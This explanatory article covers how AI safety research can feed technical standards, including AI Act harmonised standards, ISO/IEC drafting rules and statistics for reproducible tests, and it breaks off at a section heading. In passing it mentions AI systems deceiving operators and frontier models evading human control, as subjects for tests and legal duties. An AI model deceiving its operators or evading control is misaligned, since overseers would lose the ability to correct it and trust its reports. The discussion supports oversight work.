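# Designing AI safety research to feed technical standards from NIST, ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC

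## What is a technical standard, and why would a safety researcher care about one?

A technical standard is a written agreement on how to make, measure or manage something. One standard sets the dimensions of shipping containers so that a crane in any port can lift them. Others describe how to test a toy for sharp edges or how a factory should run its quality control. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard in their Guide 2 as "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that offers rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results. It is meant for "common and repeated use" and aims at an "optimum degree of order in a given context". *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),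 adopts this definition for AI.

Consensus in this definition means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, which is less than unanimity but much more than a bare majority. A recognised body has to approve the text, so an AI company's own safety policy or a research paper is not a standard, however many people follow it. A test that only its inventors know how to run doesn't meet the requirement of "common and repeated use".

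In AI, standards largely fill a legal gap. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires certain systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, but it does not state how robust they must be or how to check. Standards committees supply much of that detail, so researchers who study how AI systems fail have a fairly direct interest in what the committees write. The committees also need the research, because new standards usually build on scientific results. NIST warns that a standard written ahead of the science may prove "counterproductive, or even technically incoherent".

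### From "robust" to something an assessor can check

Article 15 of the AI Act covers robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps working properly despite errors, faults or inconsistencies in its surroundings. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that such a requirement is workable only with test suites, fault models (descriptions of what can go wrong) and acceptance criteria that others can reproduce.

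An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a hospital system reads chest X-rays and flags patients who need urgent attention.

- **The test.** The provider runs the system on 1,000 images from patients who are known to have the disease, after adding a stated amount of noise to imitate a poor scanner.
- **The record.** The provider writes down the model version, the image set, the noise settings, the random seeds, the hardware and how much the results varied between runs. A second laboratory can then repeat the work.
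- **The acceptance criterion.** The system has to find at least 90% of the cases, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval has to clear that line too.

If the system finds 930 of the 1,000 cases, the interval runs from about 91.4% to 94.6%, and the system passes. If another provider uses only 100 images and its system finds 93, the score is the same, but the interval starts at about 88%, and the system fails. Without the clause on intervals, both systems would pass, although the evidence for the second is much weaker.

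Most of the details in that requirement depend on earlier research. Researchers need to establish whether added noise resembles what goes wrong in hospitals, and whether a system that works despite noise also works with a different scanner or mix of patients. A committee can write the clause without knowing the answers, but assessors may then check something that has little to do with safety.

### Process or product, every sector or one

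The 90% rule is a *product requirement*, which specifies how the system itself must perform. The committee could instead have written a *process requirement*, which governs what the organisation does. For example, it could have required the provider to choose a robustness metric that suits the system's intended use, test against it, and document the reasons for the choice. An assessor can check this largely by reading files and interviewing staff. A process requirement is easier to agree on, and it applies to systems that nobody has built yet, but meeting it doesn't show that the system performs well.

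Standards also differ in scope. *Horizontal standards* apply to AI in any field, while *sectoral standards* (NIST calls them vertical) apply to one field, such as medicine or cars. Bisconti and Galisai argue that horizontal standards cannot contain meaningful performance thresholds, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that the horizontal standard define families of tests, such as tests of behaviour under stress or on unfamiliar inputs, and that a sectoral profile set the thresholds. A clinical profile could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy people whom the system classifies correctly) and require that the system's stated confidence stay accurate across demographic groups. A rail profile could reuse the same tests with quite different limits.

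The two distinctions are independent in principle but related in practice. A committee writing for every sector at once cannot easily set one number for all of them, so it tends to regulate the procedure for choosing a number. For example, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 brief by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, acknowledges that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system. It says they should instead set the criteria by which providers select their measures and the conditions under which they test.

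A provider might pick a flattering metric and a low threshold. On accuracy, the JRC wants requirements which ensure that the chosen metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". That helps only if an assessor has some independent basis for calling a metric inappropriate. Published research on which metrics predict real failures would provide one, and a horizontal standard could use it as a criterion for selecting metrics even where no committee would accept a threshold.

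### Three institutions that look alike from a distance

**SC 42** (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) is the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI. It writes voluntary international standards, most of them horizontal. Its members are national standards bodies, which decide by vote. Much of its output covers concepts and governance, such as terminology, risk management guidance and the data life cycle. In June 2024, NIST reviewed the committee's list and found that only 3 of 28 published projects and 4 of 33 in progress were about measurement, on subjects such as classification performance and the robustness of neural networks. None dealt with measuring the effects of deployed systems on society. Researchers who build tests could find this discouraging or see it as an opportunity to contribute.

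**JTC 21** is the European counterpart. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards bodies, set it up in June 2021, and experts join through their national standards bodies. JTC 21 adopts ISO and IEC texts as European standards and also writes new ones, some at the formal request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support the AI Act. The Commission does not draft these standards, but its officials attend the meetings as observers and counsellors, and it reviews the finished text before giving it legal effect.

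**NIST** is a US government institute for measurement science that publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Its best-known guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which helps organisations find and manage risks from the AI they build or use. NIST developed the framework in an open process with companies and the public, but no national bodies voted on it, and it is not a consensus standard in the ISO sense. NIST influences formal standards indirectly, by coordinating the positions of federal agencies, taking part in standards committees, and publishing "crosswalks" that match its framework to ISO/IEC documents. It says it wants the framework's content to end up in international standards, and it has begun to prepare early texts, called Zero Drafts, for standards bodies to take up.

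Government also plays a different role in the American and European systems. In the United States, private organisations lead the process, and the government is one participant among many. In Europe, the Commission can request a standard and then attach legal consequences to it, while the committee keeps control of the text.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Standards are voluntary by default. The strongest mechanism that changes this, at least for AI, is the European *presumption of conformity*. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the European Commission requested to support a law. If the Commission finds that the text matches the law, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission explains that this shifts the burden of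 proof to public authorities, who must disprove conformity.

*AI standardisation*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that harmonised standards generally remain voluntary for manufacturers, though the presumption of conformity helps those who use them, both with market authorities and in liability cases. A provider that uses its own method instead has to defend it point by point to an assessor who has never seen it, so most firms will presumably find the standard cheaper.

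Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each harmonised standard maps its clauses to articles of the law. The JRC adds that documents containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support a presumption at all. A safety method in an explanatory note carries none of this legal weight. A standard must also be cited in the Official Journal after CEN and CENELEC publish it. They adopted EN 18286, on quality management for AI providers, on 12 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, dates its citation to 14 October, so for three months it was a finished European standard without the presumption.

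*Certification* does not depend on any law. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation governs its AI work. A company can pay an independent body to audit it against the standard and show the certificate to customers. Because 42001 is a process standard, the certificate covers how the company runs its affairs and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

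ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. The European Commission judged that its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. The JRC attributes the mismatch to the kinds of risk each addresses. ISO and IEC work on AI has tended to protect the objectives of the organisation using the system, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. A hiring tool that quietly rejects qualified older applicants, for example, might do little harm to its owner's objectives. Firms that already use 42001 need not start again, though. The British Standards Institution's page on the new standard, *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), points them to a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system.

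Standards can also become binding through procurement and private contracts. A hospital or ministry can name a standard in its tender, and a supplier who signs the contract is then contractually obliged to comply. A large buyer can therefore make a voluntary standard close to compulsory in its own market without any legislation.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges member governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate aim such as safety. An SC 42 standard can therefore become the starting point for rules in a country that did not help write it, though the exception leaves governments considerable discretion. European standards bodies also prefer to use international standards where they can, but the Commission decided that they could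 not use 42001.

### Which parts of the AI Act depend on standards

The Act relies on harmonised standards mainly for its requirements on *high-risk systems*. These are uses that can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers ten areas:

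- risk management
- the governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, the checking of whether a system meets the requirements

The EU's AI Act relies so heavily on technical standards that delays in preparing them were one reason lawmakers postponed its high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026. Those rules now apply from December 2027 and August 2028. At the time of that update, the only harmonised standard for the Act was EN 18286, which is a process standard. The standards that would define "robust" and "accurate" in checkable terms were still in development. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has issued a non-binding robustness guide.

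A separate chapter of the Act sets duties for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These duties apply regardless of how the model is later used. Providers have to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks including harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since August 2026.

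Article 40 would also allow harmonised standards for these general-purpose duties, but the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any as of October 2026. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice, but it does not bring a presumption of conformity. The separation from the high-risk requirements is incomplete, because a high-risk system built on a general-purpose model still has to meet them, and the JRC expects the standards to work for such systems. Still, the separation determines whether a piece of research has a harmonised standard to feed into. A better way to test whether a hiring tool is robust could be included in a European standard already in preparation. A test of whether a frontier model would evade human control bears most directly on the general-purpose duties, for which no harmonised standard has been requested.

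## How does a draft become a standard, and how long does it take?

ISO and IEC develop a standard in up to six stages, from a proposal to a published text. Adding technical content becomes harder with each stage. The ISO/IEC Directives set out the procedure. The current edition, ISO/IEC (2026), is the first to give both organisations a single set of rules, and it replaces the separate supplement for JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42. It took effect on 5 October 2026, as Rossi (2026) had announced to ISO's committees in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*.

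### The six ISO and IEC stages

A project begins with a *proposal*, usually from a national standards body, that describes the document's scope and why it is needed. The committee's participating members (P-members), the national bodies that have committed to take part in its work, vote on the proposal. The ballot lasts 12 weeks, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards body Standard Norge. The proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote, and several of them must also promise to provide experts. The vote mainly settles the scope, and a researcher whose method falls outside that scope will probably need a different project.

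In the *preparatory stage*, a working group of experts writes the text. The group circulates successive working drafts until the experts are satisfied with their solution (ISO, 2020). Countries don't vote at this stage, and it is the easiest one in which to add new content. An expert can propose a test method at a meeting, defend it, and revise it for the next draft if colleagues find a flaw.

The parent committee then decides whether the draft needs the optional *committee stage*, in which the committee's national bodies comment on the draft and the working group revises it. New clauses can still be added, but normally a national body has to propose them in its comments, so an expert who wants one must first persuade colleagues in their own national body.

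The *enquiry stage* opens the draft to every ISO member for three months. To pass, the draft needs the approval of two-thirds of the committee's P-members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. Suppose a committee has 30 P-members, all of which vote yes or no, and ten other countries also vote. The draft then needs at least 20 yes votes from P-members and at most ten negative votes out of the total of 40. If exactly 20 P-members approve, the other ten have already cast all the negative votes allowed, so a no from any other country, even one that never attended a meeting, would defeat the draft.

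According to Standard Norge, a country must give technical reasons for a no vote but not for a yes vote, which cannot carry conditions. Countries can submit comments with either vote, and these comments are the last practical way to get new technical content into the text. Large additions are risky because a substantial change should lead to a second enquiry, which a committee already behind schedule will presumably resist.

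The *approval stage* is a yes-or-no vote on the final draft, too late for technical changes. Under an older ISO planning guide, this vote has the same two thresholds as the enquiry, and a committee can skip it if the draft passed the enquiry unanimously. *Publication* follows and involves only editing.

ISO's usual development tracks last 18, 24 or 36 months from the date members approve the proposal, excluding the time spent preparing it. If a project misses certain limit dates, the committee has to act or ISO may eventually cancel it. Committees can also ask for more time. In *change of development period for ISO 7372(UNTDED)* (2024), ISO/TC 154, a committee for commercial data standards, moved a revision from the 24-month track to the 36-month one after the project leader judged two years too short. The new plan put the committee ballot at about month 16, the enquiry at month 23 and publication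 at month 36. A researcher with a new method would have had well over a year to get it into the working drafts, but could have done little beyond commenting in the final 13 months.

### Documents that need less agreement

A committee that cannot reach, or does not need, the agreement required for an international standard can publish another kind of document. A *technical specification* can contain requirements and suits a subject that is still developing or on which members disagree. It needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's P-members that vote, but no ballot of all ISO members. A *publicly available specification* meets an urgent need and requires only a simple majority of the P-members that vote. It lasts at most six years unless the committee turns it into a more permanent document. A *technical report* also needs a simple majority, but it can contain only information, such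 as a survey of existing methods.

These document types are a realistic starting point for unsettled research. Luxembourg's standards body lists several examples in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). SC 42 published its 2025 document on explaining and interpreting machine learning models as a technical specification, and is preparing others on functional safety and the risks of generative AI.

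Documents that face the lower threshold also carry less force, most clearly technical reports. JTC 21, for example, is writing one to explain how its AI Act standards fit together. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the report is meant to inform organisations that will apply those standards. Such a report may bring a safety test to many readers, but it imposes no requirements, so a provider cannot fail an assessment for ignoring the test.

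### What the European route adds

A harmonised standard takes a longer path, because the European Commission has a part at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.

1. *Request.* The Commission names the legal requirements that the standards should cover. This fixes the subject matter, and CEN and CENELEC cannot begin drafting until the request is complete.
2. *Drafting.* A working group in JTC 21 writes a new text or adapts one from ISO and IEC. As in the international process, new technical content enters most easily here.
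3. *Commission assessment.* Consultants working for the Commission check whether the draft would qualify as a harmonised standard. A poor result reopens the text.
4. *Public enquiry.* National bodies vote and collect comments. Anyone in a member country can comment, including people who don't belong to the national body, although some countries close their consultation early.
5. *Formal vote.* National bodies accept or reject the final text, with votes weighted by the size of the country. Technical content can no longer change.
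6. *Citation.* The Commission reviews the published standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

The Commission's assessment can change a draft more than any single comment does. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation produces for people following JTC 21, reports that the Commission reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements it would need to support a presumption of conformity, and that the drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. In November 2025, the Commission also told JTC 21 that it would assess every requested standard before the standard went to enquiry. It therefore helps if researchers make clear which article of the Act a proposed clause serves.

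CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* (2026) gives the time each of these steps takes for harmonised standards in all fields. In 2024 the request took 1.7 years on average. Drafting took 3.1 years for a European text and 4.4 years for one based on ISO or IEC work, and the steps from publication to citation took another 1.2 years. The Commission puts the average for the whole process at 6.1 years.

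The two European bodies blame the Commission's checks for much of this, noting that they draft ordinary European standards in about 2.6 years. They have an interest in that conclusion, and the comparison doesn't prove it, because standards that carry legal weight may attract more dispute. Drafting is the longest phase even by the bodies' own figures.

The figures also suggest that an international text is a slow way into European law. JTC 21 has avoided that route for two key AI Act standards. In September 2024, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee had declined to develop them jointly with ISO and IEC.

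### EN 18286 from request to citation

EN 18286, the quality management standard, shows how long this route takes. The request dates below come from the European Parliament, the enquiry dates from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* and ETUC, and the adoption and citation dates from Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Step | Months since request |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards for high-risk AI, due April 2025 | 0 |
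| June 2025 | Commission updates the request, with a new deadline of August 2025 | 25 |
| 30 October 2025 | Public enquiry opens | 29 |
| 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry closes | 32 |
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 38 |
| 14 October 2026 | Citation takes effect | 41 |

The total is 41 months, or about 3.4 years, and 29 of those months passed before the enquiry opened. JTC 21 missed both of the Commission's deadlines but was still quicker than usual, since drafting and citing a European text takes 4.3 years on average. The first deadline had allowed 23 months for standards in all ten requested areas, although drafting alone normally takes 37.

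AI developers released several generations of models in the same period. When the Commission made its request, OpenAI's newest model was GPT-4 and Anthropic's was the first Claude. By the time of the citation, counting only whole version numbers, OpenAI had released two more generations, GPT-5 and GPT-6, and Anthropic had released four more generations of Claude.

The mismatch matters less for a quality management standard, because duties such as assigning responsibilities, controlling changes or reporting serious incidents apply to any model. A detailed test procedure could become outdated much faster. If a working group had settled on one just before this enquiry opened, the procedure would have been almost a year old by the time it gained legal force, and most likely designed around models that providers had since replaced.

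### Why the standards are late

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows JTC 21 closely, gives several causes. The Commission asked organisations with limited resources for many complex standards on a tight timetable. The committee is unusually large and diverse, so agreement takes longer. Some requirements also have no precedent in international standards, and for these the Commission is in effect asking for standards where no state of the art exists.

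ETUC reports that Commission representatives at JTC 21's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen said the delays were largely linked to a shortage of technical expertise. Some evidence supports this explanation. The group writing the standard on datasets was still asking for more contributions at the end of 2025. But the group on risk management was working through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of its draft, which looks more like disagreement than a lack of people. More experts would help the datasets group but might well slow down the risk management group.

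Delays like this also occur in fields with well-established science. According to Smith, the revision of EN 197-1, the European cement standard, has been under way for more than a decade, which suggests that the novelty of AI is only part of the problem. Radio equipment manufacturers faced new cybersecurity obligations before any harmonised standard covered them, and nearly all had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body until the EN 18031 standards gained harmonised status in 2025.

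### The decision to speed things up

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two main changes. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments. Second, a draft that received a positive result at the public enquiry could be published without a formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication.

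Some committee members object that skipping the second vote weakens consensus. In the normal procedure, a country can approve a draft at the enquiry, ask for changes, and then vote against the final text if the committee has ignored them. Without the second vote, it loses that leverage. A flaw found during the enquiry could also remain in a standard with legal force until the revision appears. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among the committee's experts over working methods, participation rules and governance, and sees a tension between meeting the deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

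CEN and CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measure is temporary. ISO has also allowed drafts to skip a final vote, but the older ISO guide required unanimous approval first, whereas the European decision required only a positive result.

The measures also mean researchers have to act earlier. A comment made at the enquiry on a fast-tracked draft may affect only the second edition. New content has to reach the drafting group or the working group before the enquiry opens, while the text is confidential and only participants can see it.

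In October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform of the EU's rules on standardisation, which it expects to cut the average development time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The changes include clearer deadlines and interim documents to support conformity. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must still agree to the proposal, so it is unlikely to help the drafts now in progress.

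### The new deadlines and the remaining drafts

Lawmakers have meanwhile given the committee more time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted on 29 May 2026, set new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and exam scoring, 16 months later than first planned
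- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, a delay of one year

The other requested standards were all unfinished in October 2026. The table combines Portail Qualité's July 2026 list with the records of individual drafts, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

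| Requested area | Draft | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Submitted for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development in July 2026 |
| Record keeping | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
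| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In development in July 2026 |
| Robustness | No separate draft on the July list | Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026, after the rewrite |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026; enquiry planned for February |

It is unclear which draft, if any, now covers robustness. In December 2025, prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness, and JTC 21 expected its enquiry to open on 11 February 2026. By July, the draft on transparency had that number. The July list shows only 17 of the committee's 35 projects in development, so the work on robustness may well continue under another number.

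Even the more advanced drafts may miss the new dates. iTeh Standards forecasts that the record-keeping standard will be published on 30 May 2027, six months before the first high-risk rules apply. If the Commission takes 0.7 years to cite it, which is the Commission's average for 2026, the presumption of conformity would begin in February 2028, two months after those rules apply. If citation takes three months, as it did for EN 18286, it would come at the end of August 2027. The publication forecast may also be too late, since iTeh's catalogue gave January 2027 for EN 18286, and CEN and CENELEC finished that standard half a year earlier.

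## What must a research result look like before a committee can use it?

To use a research finding in a standard, a working group has to restate it as clauses that tell a provider what to do and give an assessor something to check. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives contains the drafting rules for international standards, and CEN and CENELEC use an adapted version. The 2021 edition still seems to be current, since slides on the 2026 procedures from Japan's standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026) refer to it.

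### Four verbs and two kinds of text

The verb in a sentence determines how much force the sentence has. The examples below imagine a standard for software that screens job applications.

| Verb | What it expresses | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement | The provider shall report a 95% confidence interval. |
| should | Recommendation | The provider should also test on its customers' own data. |
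| may | Permission | The provider may use synthetic applications. |
| can | Possibility or ability | Rewording an application can change the recommendation. |

To claim that it follows a standard, a provider has to meet every applicable "shall" but can ignore every "should". The Directives reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as laws of nature, and give the example of the salt balance that fish need to stay healthy. "Must" is therefore not a stronger form of "shall", and if a researcher proposes that "developers must test for deception", the editors will have to replace the word.

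*Normative* text sets out what users must do to comply, and *informative* text helps them understand it. Notes and introductions are informative, but an annex can be either, depending on its label. A committee can put a complete test method in a normative annex and make it compulsory with one sentence in the main text, but if the annex is informative, users don't have to follow the method.

### Only what someone can verify

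The Directives allow a requirement only if someone can verify it objectively. They rule out phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective, and "sufficiently robust" or "well aligned" would presumably fail for the same reason. They also rule out requirements on a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless a known test can check the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for such a test.

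The restriction on long-term claims excludes much that safety researchers care about. For example, a committee could not include the requirement "The system shall not deceive its operators during its service life" without a test that determines compliance fairly quickly, even if the goal is excellent.

Process requirements satisfy the rule easily, even when meeting them reveals little about how well the system performs.

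The Directives also favor performance requirements over design requirements. In their example, a standard for tables should specify stability and strength under test rather than four wooden legs. Tests of the finished product should usually replace requirements on how the manufacturer makes it. Many AI standards instead set requirements on the provider's process, and the Directives allow some of this because performance tests can be long and expensive. Still, a training technique is usually a weak candidate for a clause, even if it works well, and a test that developers could pass with any technique is a better one.

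### The table that connects clauses to the law

A harmonised standard also needs an *Annex Z*, a table that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they support. CEN calls it Annex ZA and CENELEC calls it Annex ZZ, according to their *Checklist* for harmonised standards. The annex is informative rather than normative, but it shows which clauses a provider has to follow to gain the presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption and invites litigation.

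EY's *The Annex Z* (2024), a training presentation from the consultancy that manages the Commission's assessments of draft harmonised standards, explains how to fill in the table. Each row must point to a clause that contains requirements and show whether that clause covers the legal requirement fully or only in part. A row cannot point to informative text or to the standard's scope. It can point to a test method alone only if the law itself demands a test. EU machinery law demands one for machines that apply pesticides, so the annex of a standard on agricultural dusters refers directly to the test clauses.

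A standard can also cover more than the law does, as CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* confirms. A safety test can therefore be a normative "shall" requirement in a harmonised standard and still create no presumption of conformity if Annex Z leaves it out.

EY analysed 636 reports from October 2023 to June 2024 assessing committees' draft standards. In 42% of them, assessors identified a faulty match between the clauses and the law, and in 28% they found tests that were not reproducible or not suited to showing compliance. They wanted redrafting for 65% of the earliest drafts and 32% of those that had reached the formal vote.

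These figures come from fields such as machinery, electrical equipment and protective clothing, where laboratories have tested products for decades. AI committees will probably find it harder to supply reproducible tests.

The assessors can clarify their findings, but under EY's rules they may not advise a committee on how to make its draft compliant. The committee has to find the solution itself, so outside researchers with a working test method can help. Drafters can at least check their text against ETSI's *Common checklist for ESOs*, since a positive answer to every question makes a favourable assessment more likely.

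### What a paper often leaves out

Suppose a paper describes a test of a language model that screens job applications. The model received 2,000 pairs of applications, and the two in each pair described the same person in different words. It made the same recommendation for both in 84% of the pairs, so for about one applicant in six the recommendation depended on phrasing. This result bears directly on the AI Act's robustness requirement, but a working group could not yet turn it into a test.

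The paper needs a defined object of measurement. "Robustness" is too broad, but a laboratory can measure the share of pairs with the same content that receive the same recommendation, provided the authors define "the same content". They must identify the system just as exactly. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the first part of the ISO 5725 series, assumes that everyone measures the identical item in the same way. If a company updates its hosted model between two tests, the second laboratory measures a different item.

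A result also needs *a procedure that others can run*. The Directives require a text that qualified people can follow even if they had no part in writing it. Research papers often leave out details that affect the score, such as the exact instructions to the model, the randomness setting, or how answers that fit no category were handled. An assessor working in another country five years later probably can't email the researchers to ask for those details.

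The result needs a *stated uncertainty*. With 2,000 independent pairs, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is about 82.4% to 85.6%. That interval does not show how much the score would change if another group ran the test.

*Proprietary tools* may become unavailable. If the authors used a commercial chatbot to reword the applications and its owner retires that version, nobody can make new pairs in the same way. The formal rules do not ban proprietary material outright. ISO's standard foreword warns readers that they may need patented technology to apply a document, and since 2021 the Directives have accepted trade names for reasons of public interest or safety. A committee may still object to a test that only one company's customers can run, particularly if that company's competitors are members.

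Finally, a committee will want *evidence from more than one group*, because a single team's result may depend on habits the team never wrote down. Under the Directives, standards should build on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience", but the Directives don't specify how many studies that requires.

A committee has formal rules on verifiability and clarity, and on reproducible tests if it wants a harmonised standard, but no rule sets how much evidence is enough. Members decide by consensus, and in practice the experts who take part have to find the evidence convincing. One well-argued objection could stall a method even after three independent replications, and an unreplicated method could get through if nobody objects.

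The custom is hard to describe more precisely because standards bodies publish so little about how they work. Partly for this reason, Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. For many of these bodies, outsiders cannot find out who proposed or drafted a standard.

A field can set its own threshold for evidence, as analytical chemistry has done. *Protocol for the design, conduct and interpretation of method-performance studies* (Horwitz, 1995) presents rules that grew out of an agreement among 27 organisations. A test method needs valid results from at least eight laboratories, or an absolute minimum of five in cases such as when the equipment is very expensive. The laboratories normally have to test at least five materials, and one laboratory must have adequately tested the method beforehand.

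The general measurement standard is less strict than chemistry's minimum of eight laboratories. The 2025 edition of ISO 5725-2 covers the number of laboratories in an informative annex, which is guidance rather than a requirement. AI evaluation has no agreed minimum.

### How far apart two laboratories can be

In an *interlaboratory study*, several laboratories apply the same written method to the same items. The study separates two kinds of variation. *Repeatability* describes how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats the test under constant conditions. *Reproducibility* describes how closely they agree when the laboratory, staff and equipment change. ISO 5725 connects the two through their variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations:

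*reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance*

Suppose several laboratories run the application test on the same model. Repeated runs within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Results also vary between laboratories, with a standard deviation of 3 points, perhaps because each rewords the applications in its own style. The variances, 1 and 9, add up to 10, so the reproducibility standard deviation is the square root of 10, or about 3.16 points.

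Horwitz multiplies this figure by 2.8 to obtain the *reproducibility limit*. Two single results from different laboratories should differ by no more than this limit 95% of the time. The factor is 2.8 because the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation 1.41 times that of one result, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre (1.41 × 1.96 ≈ 2.8). In this example, the limit is about 8.9 points, so one laboratory could report 80% and another 88% for the same model without either making a mistake.

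A pass mark then could not reliably separate models that are 5 points apart. For example, the pass mark might be 80%, and two models might average 82.5% and 77.5% across all competent laboratories. If each provider uses one laboratory chosen at random, the better model fails about 21% of the time and the worse one passes about 21% of the time. A provider whose model fails could also try another laboratory.

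More testing in the same laboratory hardly helps, because averaging reduces only the within-laboratory variation. The average of 100 runs would have a standard deviation of 3.00 points, compared with 3.16 for a single run. Averaging one run from each of four laboratories would reduce it to 1.58. A single laboratory that tests both models may rank them reliably, since its bias probably affects both in much the same way. But that bias does not cancel out when a score is compared with a fixed pass mark.

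When laboratories disagree, the useful research is to find out why and remove the cause. This work may not produce a strong paper, but it largely determines whether a committee can set a pass mark.

### What a test without failures can prove

Some safety requirements concern failures that should almost never happen, such as a medical assistant recommending a lethal dose. A tester might run many trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For small rates, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

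If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. Showing at the same confidence level that it fails at most once in 10,000 cases therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. That is feasible for short questions. But if each trial is a two-hour task for an AI agent, 30,000 trials take 60,000 hours to run, and a committee would struggle to call such a test practical.

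The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which is often untrue in tests of language models. Testers commonly write a few hundred scenarios and generate many variants of each. A model that handles one variant safely will probably handle similar ones safely too, so the extra variants add little information. Suppose a tester runs 30,000 prompts, made up of 100 variants of each of 300 scenarios. If all the variants of a scenario pass or fail together, the tester effectively has 300 trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

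Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same scenario reduces the 30,000 prompts to the equivalent of about 2,750 independent ones, using a standard correction for clustered samples. The bound is then roughly 1 in 900. Chemists apply a similar rule, and Horwitz counts duplicate portions of one sample as a single material.

Other kinds of dependence are harder to correct for. If another AI model grades the answers, it may overlook the same kind of failure every time. The test prompts may also have appeared in the training data. The bound applies only to the kind of inputs the tester sampled, whereas a hostile user looks for the rare input that works and then reuses it. A requirement based on the 3/*n* rule should therefore specify how testers draw the trials and count variants, as well as how many trials they run.

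### Reproducibility for systems that vary

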